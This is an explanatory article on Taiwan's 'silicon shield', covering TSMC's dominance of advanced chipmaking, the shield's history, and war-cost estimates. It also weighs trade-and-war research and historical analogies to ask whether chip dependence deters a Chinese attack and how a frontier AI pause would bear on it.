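# Taiwan's silicon shield and the security cost of a frontier AI pause

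## What is the silicon shield?

The silicon shield is the claim that other countries' dependence on Taiwan's computer chips deters an attack on the island. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced processors, including the ones that train and run AI models. China claims Taiwan as its own territory and has never renounced the use of force. According to the argument, a war would stop the supply of chips, which would hurt China along with everyone else and give the United States and its allies a strong reason to step in. The journalist Craig Addison published the idea under that name in 2000. A newer question is whether a worldwide pause in developing the most powerful AI models would weaken the shield. The answer depends on how much of the dependence comes from AI, and on whether the dependence deters an attack at all.

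### Taiwan's status and American policy

Taiwan governs itself, with an elected president and legislature and its own armed forces and currency. Its formal name is the Republic of China, because that state's government withdrew to the island in 1949 after losing the Chinese civil war. The winning side founded the People's Republic of China, which has never ruled Taiwan but regards it as part of China. Beijing's officials call the matter an "internal affair" and, as Addison wrote in the Taipei Times (2001), refuse to rule out force. In 2005 China wrote the option of "non-peaceful means" into its Anti-Secession Law.

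Most governments recognise Beijing and have only unofficial ties with Taipei. *President Tsai publishes article in Foreign Affairs on Taiwan's democracy* (2021), from Taiwan's Presidential Office, reprints an essay by Tsai Ing-wen, president from 2016 to 2024. She wrote that Taiwan has no seat in the United Nations or most other international bodies, and that Chinese military aircraft and ships had entered its southern air defence zone almost daily since 2020.

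In 1979, the United States switched diplomatic recognition from Taipei to Beijing, and Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act. The Act commits the United States to supply Taiwan with defensive arms and to maintain its own capacity to resist the use of force against the island, but it does not commit the United States to fight. Most presidents since have left open whether they would defend Taiwan, a practice analysts call strategic ambiguity. The aim is to make Beijing doubt that it could attack unopposed, without giving Taipei a guarantee that might encourage it to declare independence. The United States has at times hinted strongly that it would intervene. In 1996, when China fired missiles into the Taiwan Strait before the island's first free presidential election, President Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area.

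### What TSMC does and why its chips are hard to replace

The argument centres on TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company. TSMC is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by other firms. Nvidia and Apple, for example, own no chip factories (fabs) for their main processors. They send designs to TSMC, which builds the circuits on discs of silicon called wafers. TSMC earned $46.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. Processes of 7 nanometres (nm) and newer brought in 79% of its wafer revenue. The nanometre label names a generation of manufacturing technology, with smaller numbers for newer generations, and no longer corresponds to the size of any one feature on the chip.

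In 2023, TSMC, Samsung and Intel were the only three companies that could make logic chips, which process data rather than store it, below 10 nm at commercial scale, according to the Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* (2023). Intel and Samsung brought 2 nm devices to market in early 2026, ahead of TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). The difficulty is in making such chips in huge volumes for outside customers with few defects. The yield, or share of usable chips on a wafer, determines how many chips reach customers and what each one costs. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) identifies yield as TSMC's strength. It also cites the more than 300 firms in Taiwan, located close to one another, that cover design, fabrication, packaging and testing.

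A rival with money would still need time. *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser et al., 2024) puts the lead time for a new fab at more than five years in some cases. Roger Chifeng Liu's *Beyond the Silicon Shield* adds that a rival would need unwritten process knowledge and the trust of customers who hand over their designs. There is little spare capacity in the meantime, since TSMC's 5/4 nm and 3 nm lines were fully booked in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026).

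A finished wafer needs advanced packaging before it yields a usable AI chip. This step places the processor beside stacks of fast memory on a shared base, with thousands of fine connections between them. TSMC does much of this work itself, under the name CoWoS. Ordinary packaging is easier to find elsewhere. Varadarajan and colleagues estimate that Taiwan had 28% of the world's assembly, test and packaging capacity in 2022, and mainland China had 30%. Those figures cover every kind of chip, so they understate how hard it is to replace the packaging used for AI chips.

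Taiwan depends on the chip trade as well. Its semiconductor trade surplus grew from 6.2% of GDP in 2018 to 13.0% in 2022, as Jones and Krulikowski (2024) calculated in a briefing for the US International Trade Commission.

### How much of the world's supply comes from Taiwan

The widely repeated claim that Taiwan makes 60% of the world's chips is wrong as worded. Another common claim, that it makes 90% of the advanced ones, was right for a particular definition but is now out of date. The Heritage Foundation's *Taiwan's Semiconductor Dilemma* includes versions of both, giving Taiwan 60% of "microchip manufacturing" and 92% of the most advanced chips.

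The 60% almost certainly began as a share of foundry revenue. According to figures from the research firm DIGITIMES in *Taiwan and the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2023), Taiwanese companies in the top ten had 62% of that market in 2021 and 65% in 2022. Foundry revenue excludes chips that companies make to their own designs, which include nearly all memory and most of Intel's output. It also assigns chips by the company's nationality, so a wafer from a TSMC plant in Japan counts as Taiwanese. Counting all types of chip by factory location, Taiwan had about 18% of the world's capacity in 2022. The 60% could also come from a TrendForce estimate, reported in PC Gamer's *Taiwan continues to dominate the semiconductor industry*, that Taiwan had 61% of processes at 16 nm and below.

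The 90% figure goes back to the Semiconductor Industry Association's 2021 study *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era*, which placed 92% of capacity below 10 nm in Taiwan and 8% in South Korea. The association's later figures, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese research firm says TSMC will maintain foundry lead*, give Taiwan 69% and South Korea 31% in 2022. People still repeat the older number. Focus Taiwan's *Tech expert and witness to semiconductor boom, urges Taiwan to think big* (2024) gives Taiwan 90% of "high-end chips", and the Stimson Center gave it about 90% of the most advanced logic chips in May 2026. Neither source specifies a process cut-off.

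| What the figure counts | Taiwan's share | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity for all chips, by location | 18% | 2022 | Varadarajan and colleagues |
| Capacity below 10 nm, by location | 92% | 2021 report | Semiconductor Industry Association |
| Logic capacity below 10 nm, by location | 69% | 2022 | Tom's Hardware |
| Logic capacity at 10–22 nm, by location | 40% | 2022 | Tom's Hardware |
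| Logic capacity at 28 nm and older, by location | 30% | 2022 | Tom's Hardware |
| Foundry revenue, Taiwanese firms in the top ten | 65% | 2022 | *Taiwan and the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain* |
| Foundry revenue, TSMC alone | 72.5% | Q2 2026 | TrendForce |

Taiwan's lead in foundry revenue has grown with the AI boom. TSMC has 72.5% of the total, Samsung 5.9%, and SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry, 5.4%. The three other Taiwanese firms in TrendForce's top ten bring Taiwan's share to about 78%, in line with the "over 78%" given by Taiwan's representative in Singapore in *Taiwan at the Core* (Tung, 2026). Part of the growth in Taiwan's lead reflects the high prices of AI processors, so it overstates the growth in the number of chips.

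None of these shares measures the dependence that matters for deterrence, which is how much a country would be harmed if Taiwan's chips stopped coming. A country that buys a few chips it can't replace may be harmed more than one that buys many but could get by for a year on stocks and older parts.

### Where the idea came from

Addison, a former editor of the trade magazine *Electronic Business Asia*, set out the argument in *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China* (Addison, 2000), published in the International Herald Tribune in September 2000. His model was the Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition said it was defending Kuwait from Saddam Hussein but, in his view, was motivated more by oil. Taiwan was by then the third-largest producer of information technology hardware, after the United States and Japan. An attack on its factories would indirectly hit IBM, Dell, Hewlett-Packard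 and Cisco, and Addison thought this made American intervention "highly probable" despite a policy he called "intentionally vague".

By May 2001, when he previewed his book *Silicon Shield* in the Taipei Times, Addison had changed "highly probable" to "certain". George W. Bush had said the month before that American forces would protect Taiwan. Addison added that over 300 American firms that designed chips but owned no fabs bought more than half of their wafers from Taiwanese foundries.

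The argument changed with the industry. During the following decade, much of Taiwan's assembly of laptops and phones moved to factories in China, still under Taiwanese ownership. Addison's 2009 documentary therefore emphasized the damage that China would do to itself. An article about the film in the Taipei Times (2009) quoted Intel's Andy Grove on "the computing equivalent of mutually assured destruction". Addison later described the shift on the industry website SemiWiki, where he credits Taiwan with 90% of the world's IT products at the time of the book. That figure seems too high, since he ranked Taiwan third in 2000.

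The phrase reached a much wider public through Tsai's essay in the November/December 2021 issue of *Foreign Affairs*. In one sentence of the long article, Tsai called the chip industry a "silicon shield" with which Taiwan could protect "itself and others" from authoritarian attempts to disrupt supply chains. Her description is vaguer than Addison's thesis and does not mention American intervention. Her government was divided over the term. Soon afterwards, a Taiwanese ministry said that it was "more appropriate" to speak of an important position in the global supply chain, as the Taipei Times (2022) reported.

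Since then, writers have broadened the phrase to cover new policies. A 2024 proposal in The Diplomat for a "Silicon Shield 2.0" treats TSMC's plants in Arizona, Japan and Germany as extensions of Taiwan's influence, although many Taiwanese see them as a loss of protection. The Stimson Center asks whether the shield could become an "AI shield".

### Two mechanisms

Current versions of the argument combine two claims, both of which appear in *Trump's Trade Policy Feeds Taiwan's Growing U.S. Skepticism*, David Sacks's commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations. The first is that China will hold back because losing Taiwanese chips would cripple its own manufacturing. The second is that other countries will work to prevent a war, and come to Taiwan's defence if one starts, because losing those chips would set off a global depression.

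The first claim is that China would harm itself by invading, whether or not other countries intervened. For this to be true, Chinese industry must use large numbers of Taiwanese chips and have no ready substitute, and the fabs must stop working after an invasion. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in August 2022 that an invasion would leave the company's factories "non-operable". According to the Taipei Times (2022), he saw TSMC's place in the Chinese economy as a deterrent. The argument depends heavily on China's access to the chips. Taiwan supplied about 36% of China's chip imports when Domino Theory surveyed Taiwanese experts in 2024, but American export controls were making TSMC's most advanced chips harder for Chinese firms to get.

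The second claim depends on what other governments would do and what Beijing expects them to do. This mechanism would work even if China bought nothing from Taiwan, so long as Washington and Tokyo needed the chips and Beijing believed they would act on that need. The two claims are easy to confuse. One of Domino Theory's interviewees credits Addison's 2000 article with the argument about China's own supply, but the article's argument relies on American intervention throughout. Jared McKinney's *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence* (2024) correctly describes how the shield began as an analogy with Kuwait's oil and how, by 2021, China had also become dependent on Taiwan's chips.

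Chips are also only one reason outside powers care about Taiwan. Sacks points out that American interest in Taiwan's security is older than the semiconductor. If all chip production left the island tomorrow, the chance of American intervention would fall, but not to zero, and the silicon shield is the size of that drop.

### A way to compare the costs and gains of an attack

A simple inequality keeps these effects apart. An attack looks worthwhile to Beijing when

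V + S > M + C + qL

On the left side, V is the political value of taking Taiwan, and S is the gain from denying its chips to rivals. On the right side, M is China's military and political losses if no one intervenes, C is its economic loss, q is the chance of outside intervention, and L is the further loss from that intervention. All of them are expected values as China's leaders see them, relative to leaving things as they are. American resolve therefore affects the comparison only through what China's leaders believe about it, even if they are wrong.

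The self-harm mechanism works through C and the intervention mechanism through q. Strategic ambiguity keeps q between zero and one, and American officials have shown little wish to raise or lower it. After President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that US policy on Taiwan was unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan.

Dependence on Taiwan's chips can raise S as well. If American companies and armed forces cannot do without the chips, then cutting them off hurts a rival more, and The Diplomat's article concedes that a disruption would probably damage the United States and its allies more than China. Suppose that dependence grows, and write ΔC, Δq and ΔS for the resulting changes. The growth makes an attack less attractive only if

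ΔC + L × Δq > ΔS

Greater dependence on Taiwan can make an attack less or more attractive, as some invented numbers show. Let L be 100, and suppose greater dependence raises q from 0.5 to 0.6, which adds 10 to the expected loss from attacking. If China shares in the dependence, C might rise by 4 and S by 6, making an attack less attractive by 8. If China cannot buy the chips while its rivals build their economies on them, C might not rise at all and S might rise by 12. An attack then becomes more attractive by 2, even though the world needs Taiwan more than before. The effect therefore depends on whose dependence is growing, which can't be determined from a market share.

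The inequality is a way to organize the factors in Beijing's decision. No one outside the Chinese leadership can observe the values of its terms, so it is better at showing the direction of a change's effect than its size. A blockade and an invasion need separate values, since a blockade would do China less harm and might stop chip exports without delivering the island. The inequality also leaves out timing. Beijing may think an attack worthwhile and still prefer to wait if it expects the balance to improve.

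### What a frontier AI pause means

A frontier AI pause is an international agreement that stops or caps the training of AI models more capable than today's. Training is the computation that produces a model. Such a pause would not restrict inference, which is running the finished model for its users, so data centres would still need chips. An agreement to limit the making or sale of chips would be a different and stricter measure.

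In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, called for industry coordination on the pace of progress and for global cooperation. He was asking for a slowdown more than a stop. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models that same month after safety incidents. As of early October 2026, no international agreement to stop or cap frontier training is in force.

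## Does dependence on Taiwan's chips deter an attack?

Dependence on Taiwan's chips means China would lose more by attacking, which probably makes an attack somewhat less likely. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that this dependence would stop an attack China's leaders otherwise wanted to make. They have political reasons to accept very large losses, and American conduct in 2026 gave them little reason to think that chips guarantee US intervention.

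### What a blockade or a war would cost

In February 2026 Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan, one of several outcomes it considered, would cost the world about $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6% of global GDP (reprinted in Insurance Journal, 2026). That is more than either the Covid pandemic or the 2007–09 financial crisis cost. An earlier edition, which ran in The Columbian as *Xi, Biden and the $10 trillion cost of war over Taiwan*, gave a similar total.

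| First-year change in GDP | War, with US forces involved | Blockade lasting a year | Higher tension, no major crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | −9.6% | −5.3% | −0.2% |
| China | −11% | −8.9% | −0.6% |
| United States | −6.6% | −3.2% | −0.2% |
| Taiwan | −40% (assumed) | −12.5% | – |

China's economy last shrank over a full year in 1976, so a contraction caused by a war or a blockade would be far outside its recent experience. In a war, some countries that did no fighting would lose more than China. South Korea's GDP would fall by 23% and Japan's by 14.7%.

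The model combines three kinds of damage: lost chips, lost trade and financial panic. Its chip estimate uses 2024 data, in which Taiwan has 62% of capacity for cutting-edge logic chips (defined without a process cut-off) and 31% for less advanced ones. It assumes that production in chip-using industries falls in line with the supply of chips, because a product missing one essential part can't ship. A blockade would therefore cut output of advanced electronics such as smartphones by 60%, and output of cars and home electronics by 30%. In a war, China would also stop exporting its own chips. Outside China, output would then fall by 75% for advanced electronics and 65% for cars and home electronics, while Chinese manufacturers would face a chip shortfall of 30%.

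The economists assume that trade between the United States and China stops completely in a war, and that each side imposes 50% tariffs on the other in a blockade. American allies impose smaller barriers. The economists also assume a jump in financial market volatility, which in the war scenario is about as large as the one after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

These totals do not isolate the part of China's loss that comes from chips, because the model avoids double counting by keeping only the larger of the chip shock and the trade shock for each industry. Bloomberg Economics attributes the blockade losses mostly to chips, but a war that ended all trade with the United States would hurt China badly even if Taiwan made none. Magnier, in *Sanctions against China in case of a Taiwan war*, reported a separate estimate that sanctions by the G7 group of rich democracies could cost the world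 economy $3 trillion. The silicon shield accounts for only the part of the loss that would disappear if the chips came from somewhere else.

The estimates are also uncertain. Both scenarios last a year for ease of comparison, though the economists think a war of a few months is plausible and expect a blockade to end much sooner. The scenarios leave out nuclear weapons and attacks on the American or Chinese homeland. Stockpiles could reduce the damage. If every chip-dependent industry stopped completely, the global loss in a war would exceed 15% of GDP. A 2016 RAND Corporation study estimated that a year of severe war would cost China 25–35% of its GDP and the United States 5–10%. China's loss would be very large on either estimate, but the two differ by a factor of two or three.

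A blockade would cost China 8.9% of GDP and a war would cost it 11%, so China would suffer most of the economic damage even if American forces never fought. If Beijing believes these numbers, the deterrent effect of this self-inflicted damage does not depend on American willingness to fight.

### Would Beijing accept the losses?

Large economic losses deter an attack only if China's leaders think they outweigh what it would achieve. *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2023) argues that China would "almost certainly attack regardless of the economic fallout" if Taiwan formally declared independence. China wanted unification before the chip industry existed, and keeping unification possible matters more to it than economic growth.

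This objection is persuasive, but it covers a narrow case. If Taiwan declared independence, restraint would mean losing the island for good, so the political value to China of attacking (V in the earlier inequality) would jump. The objection has little bearing on a year without such a declaration. President Lai Ching-te's government has largely stopped short of pushing for formal independence, and most Taiwanese prefer the present arrangement. CFR also grants that the chip industry restrains China by raising its costs. That is hard to reconcile with its conclusion that chips do not make war less likely, unless Beijing ignores costs altogether.

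Gradual separation is the harder case. According to Bloomberg Economics, Xi sees Taiwan slipping away, a view reinforced by the Democratic Progressive Party's repeated election wins and by polls in which most residents call themselves Taiwanese rather than Chinese. He could conclude that peaceful unification had become impossible even if Taipei never declared independence, and Taiwan has less control over that judgement than over its own constitution.

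Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours a more restrained foreign policy, argued in 2022 that if chip losses can deter China, it will wait to attack until it can make its own chips. It also argued that a chip shortage won't stop China if it is willing to accept a war with the United States. Even if the first claim is right, a ten-year delay would be worth a lot to Taiwan. The second claim holds only if China would accept losses of any size. A government prepared to lose 15% of GDP might attack if it expected to lose 11% but not if it expected to lose 17%, and losing access to chips could account for the difference.

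Military risk probably restrains Beijing more than chips do. Bloomberg Economics judges that China could overwhelm Taiwan's defences, but that American intervention could deny it victory. A failed invasion would be a catastrophe for the Communist Party, which has staked its legitimacy on unification. *Costly Conflict*, from the United States Institute of Peace, acknowledges that no outsider knows what losses Xi would tolerate to achieve or avoid a given outcome.

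### Do chips move Washington?

The argument that chips would bring the United States into a war starts with how much Americans would lose. TSMC's ten largest customers have a combined market value of $14 trillion, and the largest technology companies make up more than 30% of the S&P 500. Apple could lose over 90% of its iPhone sales. The Semiconductor Industry Association estimated in a 2021 study that replacing Taiwan's foundries would take at least three years and $350 billion. A president who stood aside would therefore face a long shortage, a stock market crash and the anger of the country's most powerful companies.

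Prominent Americans have linked Taiwan's chips to its defense. Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, wrote in 2022 that Washington saw the need to deter Beijing from seizing the chips. Defense Priorities lists Hal Brands, Michael Beckley and Jason Matheny among the writers who treat chips as an added reason to defend the island. Taiwanese officials encourage the idea. In September 2026 a senior Taiwanese diplomat said it was in America's own interest to arm Taiwan so that it could protect its freedom and supply the world with semiconductors, according to AsiaOne's *Arming Taiwan an important US interest, Taipei official says after Trump-Xi summit* (2026).

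American interest in Taiwan predates its chip industry, however, as Sacks noted. President Truman sent the Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait in June 1950. The United States signed a defence treaty with Taipei in 1954 and sent naval forces to support it during the crisis of 1958, decades before TSMC opened in 1987. The reasons for those commitments still apply: Taiwan sits in the chain of islands that limits the Chinese navy's access to the Pacific, and American allies would take the island's fall as a sign of what they could expect themselves. Past American conduct can't show how much chips have added to these reasons.

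Defense Priorities accepts that losing the chips would hurt the United States but denies that this justifies fighting, because a war with China would do far more damage than the shortage. The Bloomberg figures support this for the first year, when the United States would lose 3.2% of GDP in a blockade and 6.6% in a war. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, extends the argument to TSMC's $250 billion investment in American plants. He thinks the investment may come to look like a bribe to draw the United States into defending Taiwan, and says that guarding TSMC's factories cannot justify intervention.

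The comparison of 3.2% with 6.6% leaves out the years of shortage after a lost war or a long blockade, and everything Washington values besides GDP. It also compares outcomes after deterrence has failed. If a threat to intervene deters an attack, the United States loses very little, so threatening a war can make sense even when fighting it would not. Chips therefore give Washington a strong reason to threaten intervention but a weaker reason to intervene. Beijing can see this too, so dependence on chips may add less to the expected chance of intervention (q) than the size of the American stake suggests.

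### The delayed arms package

In 2026, a stalled arms sale gave Beijing some evidence about American priorities. The $14 billion package would be the largest American arms sale to Taiwan. It includes Patriot interceptors and other air defence missiles, a command system and radar. Taiwan's government says it urgently needs them.

Tom's Hardware's *Trump calls $14 billion Taiwan arms deal a 'negotiating chip' with China* reported in May that Congress had approved the package in January and that it needed only President Trump's signature. But in August the senior Republican Michael McCaul expected Trump to submit the deal to Congress soon, according to Focus Taiwan's *Trump to send US$14 billion Taiwan arms package to Congress* (2026), so it seems the deal had not yet been formally submitted.

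Trump explained the delay after meeting Xi in Beijing in May. "I'm holding that in abeyance, and it depends on China," he told Fox News, calling the package "a very good negotiating chip". He did not say what he wanted in return. Deccan Herald's *Donald Trump makes a high-risk move to win over Xi Jinping* noted that Trump had been pressing China to buy American aircraft, soybeans and beef.

Beijing is also believed to have used the summit as leverage, warning before Xi's September visit to Washington that it would cancel the meeting if Trump approved the arms sale to Taiwan (*Arms, chips and communiqués*, 2026). After the visit, analysts told Focus Taiwan that Washington might delay the sale because the two leaders had two more meetings planned that year (*U.S. may delay Taiwan arms sale amid more Trump-Xi meetings*, 2026).

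The first of those took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the package was still awaiting approval afterwards. Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute expected no announcement for at least a month, according to Fakti.bg's *Expert: No breakthrough on Taiwan issue after Trump–Xi meeting*. He thought one could come after the G20 summit, which The Standard's *Pyongyang's Beijing pivot* (2026) dates to 14–15 December in Miami. No approval had been reported by the start of December 2026.

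The delay counts against a simple version of the intervention mechanism. Spending on AI was at a record and TSMC held more of the foundry market than ever, yet the president treated Taiwan's defences as something to trade. Taiwan's government had made the chip argument openly. NDTV's *Taiwan 'Urgently Needs' $14 Billion US Arms, Says Deal 'Up To' Trump* quotes the deputy foreign minister, Chen Ming-chi, as saying that Taiwan "stands in the middle of the whole AI revolution". In 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, promised that American forces would "fight and win" if deterrence failed. A year later he did not mention Taiwan on stage, according to Strategic Analysis' *What a Taiwan war would mean*.

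Other evidence points the other way. The administration cleared a separate $11 billion package in December 2025, and a bipartisan group of senators told Trump that support for Taiwan was not negotiable. Chen listed the war in the Middle East among the factors behind the delay. According to the Chinese account in Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan*, Trump said at Shenzhen only that the United States "does not support" Taiwanese independence. That is the long-standing American wording, and Beijing had wanted the stronger "opposes".

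A president who withholds missiles to bargain in peacetime could still intervene once a blockade had cut off Apple's and Nvidia's supply. The delay more certainly weakens Taiwan's own defences, which lowers the military losses China would expect even if no one intervened (M), and chips can't make up for missing interceptors.

### What research on trade and war finds

Scholars have long disputed whether trade prevents war, with conflicting statistical results. John Oneal and Bruce Russett (1997) studied pairs of countries from 1950 to 1985 and found fewer military disputes where trade was large relative to both economies. Katherine Barbieri (1996) studied 1870 to 1938, measured dependence by each partner's share of the other's total trade, and found that heavily interdependent pairs had more disputes.

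The effect of trade on peace is hard to measure partly because conflict also affects trade. Firms avoid trading with countries they expect their own country to fight, so pairs of countries at peace would trade more even if trade did nothing to prevent war. When Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny (2004) estimated both effects together, the benefit of trade for peace disappeared. Håvard Hegre, Oneal and Russett (2010) found it again with a different model specification.

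A study by Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig (2008) fits Taiwan better. Using data from 1950 to 2000, they found that trade between two countries made conflict between them less likely, while openness to trade with the rest of the world made it more likely. A country with other suppliers and customers can more easily do without any one partner. By this logic, China's restraint depends on how easily it could replace Taiwan's chips.

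These studies test only the self-harm mechanism, which is whether trade between two countries prevents war between them. They don't test whether a third country's dependence on the potential victim prevents an attack. They also measure total trade, so a billion dollars of irreplaceable processors counts the same as a billion dollars of furniture.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect mixed results. James Morrow pointed out in 1999 that if trade makes a country less willing to fight, its opponent can demand more from it. The country that fears war backs down further, the other pushes harder, and the chance of war may stay the same. In the Taiwan Strait, if China feared losing chips, it might tolerate bolder steps from Taipei up to some limit, and the danger would be misjudging that limit.

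Dale Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, argues that most of this research measures present trade when it should measure expected trade. In a 1996 article and in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), he holds that leaders act on the trade they expect in future. A country that depends heavily on trade and expects it to continue has a strong reason for peace. A country with the same level of trade and dependence that expects others to cut it off has much less to lose from war, and it may attack before its position gets worse.

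Some invented numbers show how much expectations matter. Suppose access to Taiwan's chips is worth 10 to China each year, and China's leaders look ten years ahead. If they are certain of continued access, an attack would forfeit 100. If they think each year brings a 20% chance of a permanent cut-off, the expected value of that access is

10 × (0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 36

An attack now forfeits about a third as much, although China is buying exactly the same number of chips.

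Copeland's clearest example is Japan in 1941. The United States supplied most of Japan's oil until it froze Japanese assets in July and in effect cut off sales. Japan's leaders expected their stocks to run down and their forces to weaken. In December they attacked Pearl Harbor and moved south to take the oil of the Dutch East Indies. The example is imperfect because the embargo was a response to Japan's war in China, which had begun in 1937. Expectations are also hard to measure independently, so it is easy to find pessimism in the records of a government that went to war.

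Only part of Copeland's theory applies to Taiwan. If China expected its future chip supply to shrink, it would have less to lose by attacking, as in the calculation above. But China has less incentive to seize fabs than Japan had to seize oil wells, because captured fabs are far harder to restart. Under Copeland's theory, export controls also matter for deterrence, because they affect China's expectations about supply as well as its current purchases.

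### Cotton, 1914 and Russian gas

The Confederacy's use of cotton in the American Civil War is the closest historical match to the intervention mechanism. The Confederacy was a breakaway territory whose leaders expected Britain, the leading industrial power, to protect it because Britain needed its cotton. According to the historian Sven Beckert, America supplied 77% of the cotton Britain used in the late 1850s. Senator James Henry Hammond of South Carolina declared in 1858 that "Cotton is king" and predicted that Britain would collapse without it. When war began in 1861, Southern planters and merchants held back their crop to force Britain to recognise the Confederacy.

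Britain stayed neutral in the American Civil War even though mills in Lancashire closed and hundreds of thousands of people needed relief. The cabinet considered mediation in 1862 and decided against it. Intervention risked war with the Union, which could threaten Canada and sold Britain grain. British opposition to slavery also made an alliance with the Confederacy harder. In addition, the mills had large stocks when the war began, and growers in India and Egypt expanded their cotton output.

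Taiwan is better placed than the Confederacy in some respects. Bloomberg Economics estimates that chip inventories would run out within weeks in a blockade. Nobody can expand advanced chip production in two seasons. Washington also has a long security relationship with Taipei, which Britain did not have with the Confederacy. But the central calculation in London was the one Defense Priorities describes for Washington, that a country can suffer badly from losing a supply and still judge that a war to restore it would be worse.

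Europe in 1914 is the standard example of trade failing to keep the peace, because Germany went to war with Britain, its largest export market. Copeland attributes the war partly to German fears of losing access to markets and raw materials, though many historians give more weight to fear of Russia's growing army. Erik Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu (2012) question whether 1914 is a failure of interdependence. The war began between Austria-Hungary and Serbia and spread through Russia, whose economic ties to its opponents were weaker than those among the Western powers. The more closely linked states had settled several earlier crises without fighting, but alliances pulled them into this war.

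That reading matters for Taiwan because a crisis there could also begin without a decision to accept the losses of war. Chinese and Taiwanese forces are operating closer and closer to each other, and Bloomberg Economics warns that a misstep could escalate. A government that would never choose in advance to lose 11% of GDP may still incur that loss through a series of smaller decisions.

Russian gas is a more recent test. Russia supplied about 45% of the European Union's gas imports in 2021, according to the International Energy Agency, and European governments had long hoped the trade would restrain Moscow. Some of the gas crossed Ukraine, and Ukrainian officials opposed Nord Stream 2, a new pipeline under the Baltic Sea, partly because they believed Russia's need for their pipelines protected them. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, before Nord Stream 2 had carried any gas to customers.

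Ukrainian officials hoped that Russia's use of their country as a gas route would deter an attack. But Russia could invade without losing the route, and gas kept flowing through Ukraine until a transit contract expired at the end of 2024. A chip fab would not keep running in the same way under bombardment or blockade, so an attack on Taiwan would carry an economic penalty that the invasion of Ukraine did not.

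Europe's dependence on Russia also gave Moscow a reason to expect a mild response. Taiwan faces a similar danger because the United States relies heavily on Chinese critical minerals and magnets, which Beijing could stop exporting. Bloomberg Economics leaves this out of its estimate of American losses. Reliance on China makes American intervention less likely, which weakens any deterrence that comes from dependence on Taiwan's chips.

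The three cases show that dependence doesn't make war impossible. We can't infer from them how often dependence prevents war, because they are famous as cases where it failed to, and crises that trade helped to calm attract less attention.

### Threatening to disable the fabs

In "Broken Nest", a 2021 article in the US Army War College journal *Parameters*, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed deliberately strengthening the self-harm mechanism. They doubted that the United States could still be sure of defeating an invasion, and wanted a way to deter one without threatening a great-power war. They mainly proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded. The destruction would be triggered automatically, so that Beijing could not hope for Taiwan to back down, and the United States would help to evacuate the engineers. China would gain Taiwan without the island's most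 valuable industry, and Chinese manufacturers would lose a vital supplier.

Taiwanese officials rejected the idea of destroying TSMC's plants. Chen Ming-tong, then head of the National Security Bureau, told legislators in 2022 that this was unnecessary because TSMC could not make advanced chips without foreign equipment and materials. In 2023 the American congressman Seth Moulton mentioned blowing up TSMC as one idea for deterring China. Taiwan's defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, replied that the armed forces would not tolerate it. Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official on the same panel as Moulton, objected that it would do $2 trillion of damage to the world economy in the first year.

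Chen's reply exposes the proposal's main weakness. A threat deters only if it makes the outcome worse than the attacker already expects. If Beijing believes that an invasion would stop the fabs anyway, through damage, power cuts or the loss of foreign supplies, then explosives add little. They would make a temporary loss permanent, but would also hurt Taiwan and its friends for years. In the earlier inequality, destruction raises China's economic loss (C) and also guarantees that its rivals lose the chips (S). The proposal helps only if Beijing cares more about its own loss than about its rivals' loss.

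A threat to destroy the fabs would also do little to deter a blockade. China could cut off the island without landing troops, and Taiwan would have to decide whether to destroy its largest industry while it might still be saved. Bloomberg Economics expects chip exports to recover after a blockade if the fabs remain intact. Beijing would know that this gives Taiwan's government a strong reason to wait.

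McKinney and Harris wanted their plan to offer an alternative to a great-power war, but Beijing could take it as a sign that Washington did not intend to fight. Beijing would then think intervention less likely, and Taiwan could lose more deterrence than it gained.

### Why deterrence is hard to observe

China has not attacked Taiwan in the quarter-century since Addison named the silicon shield, but this does not show that chips deterred it. American forces may have deterred it, China's military may not have been ready, or its leaders may have preferred to wait. China also did not invade in the decades before Taiwan made chips.

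The years of peace are only weak evidence that chips deter an attack. As a rough illustration with invented numbers, suppose the chance of avoiding an attack in any year is 98% if chips deter and 97% if they make no difference. Each year without an attack then favours deterrence by a ratio of 0.98 to 0.97. Over 25 years the ratio compounds to about 1.3 to 1, which would raise someone's confidence in the shield from 50% to about 56%.

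Studying crises instead of quiet years biases the sample if dependence works best by discouraging governments from starting a crisis at all, because the crises that do occur are mainly the cases where it was too weak. Researchers also disagree about which cases to include. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett compiled dozens of episodes in which one state tried to deter an attack on another. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein re-examined them in 1990 and rejected all but a small minority, often because they found no good evidence that anyone had planned an attack.

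The best evidence would be records of Chinese leaders citing chip losses as a reason not to attack, but such records may not become public for decades, if ever. Without them, the most useful test is whether Chinese behaviour changes when dependence on chips changes and other conditions stay roughly the same. If Beijing stockpiled the specific chips it gets from Taiwan while preparing its forces, that would also suggest its planners take the loss seriously and are trying to reduce it.

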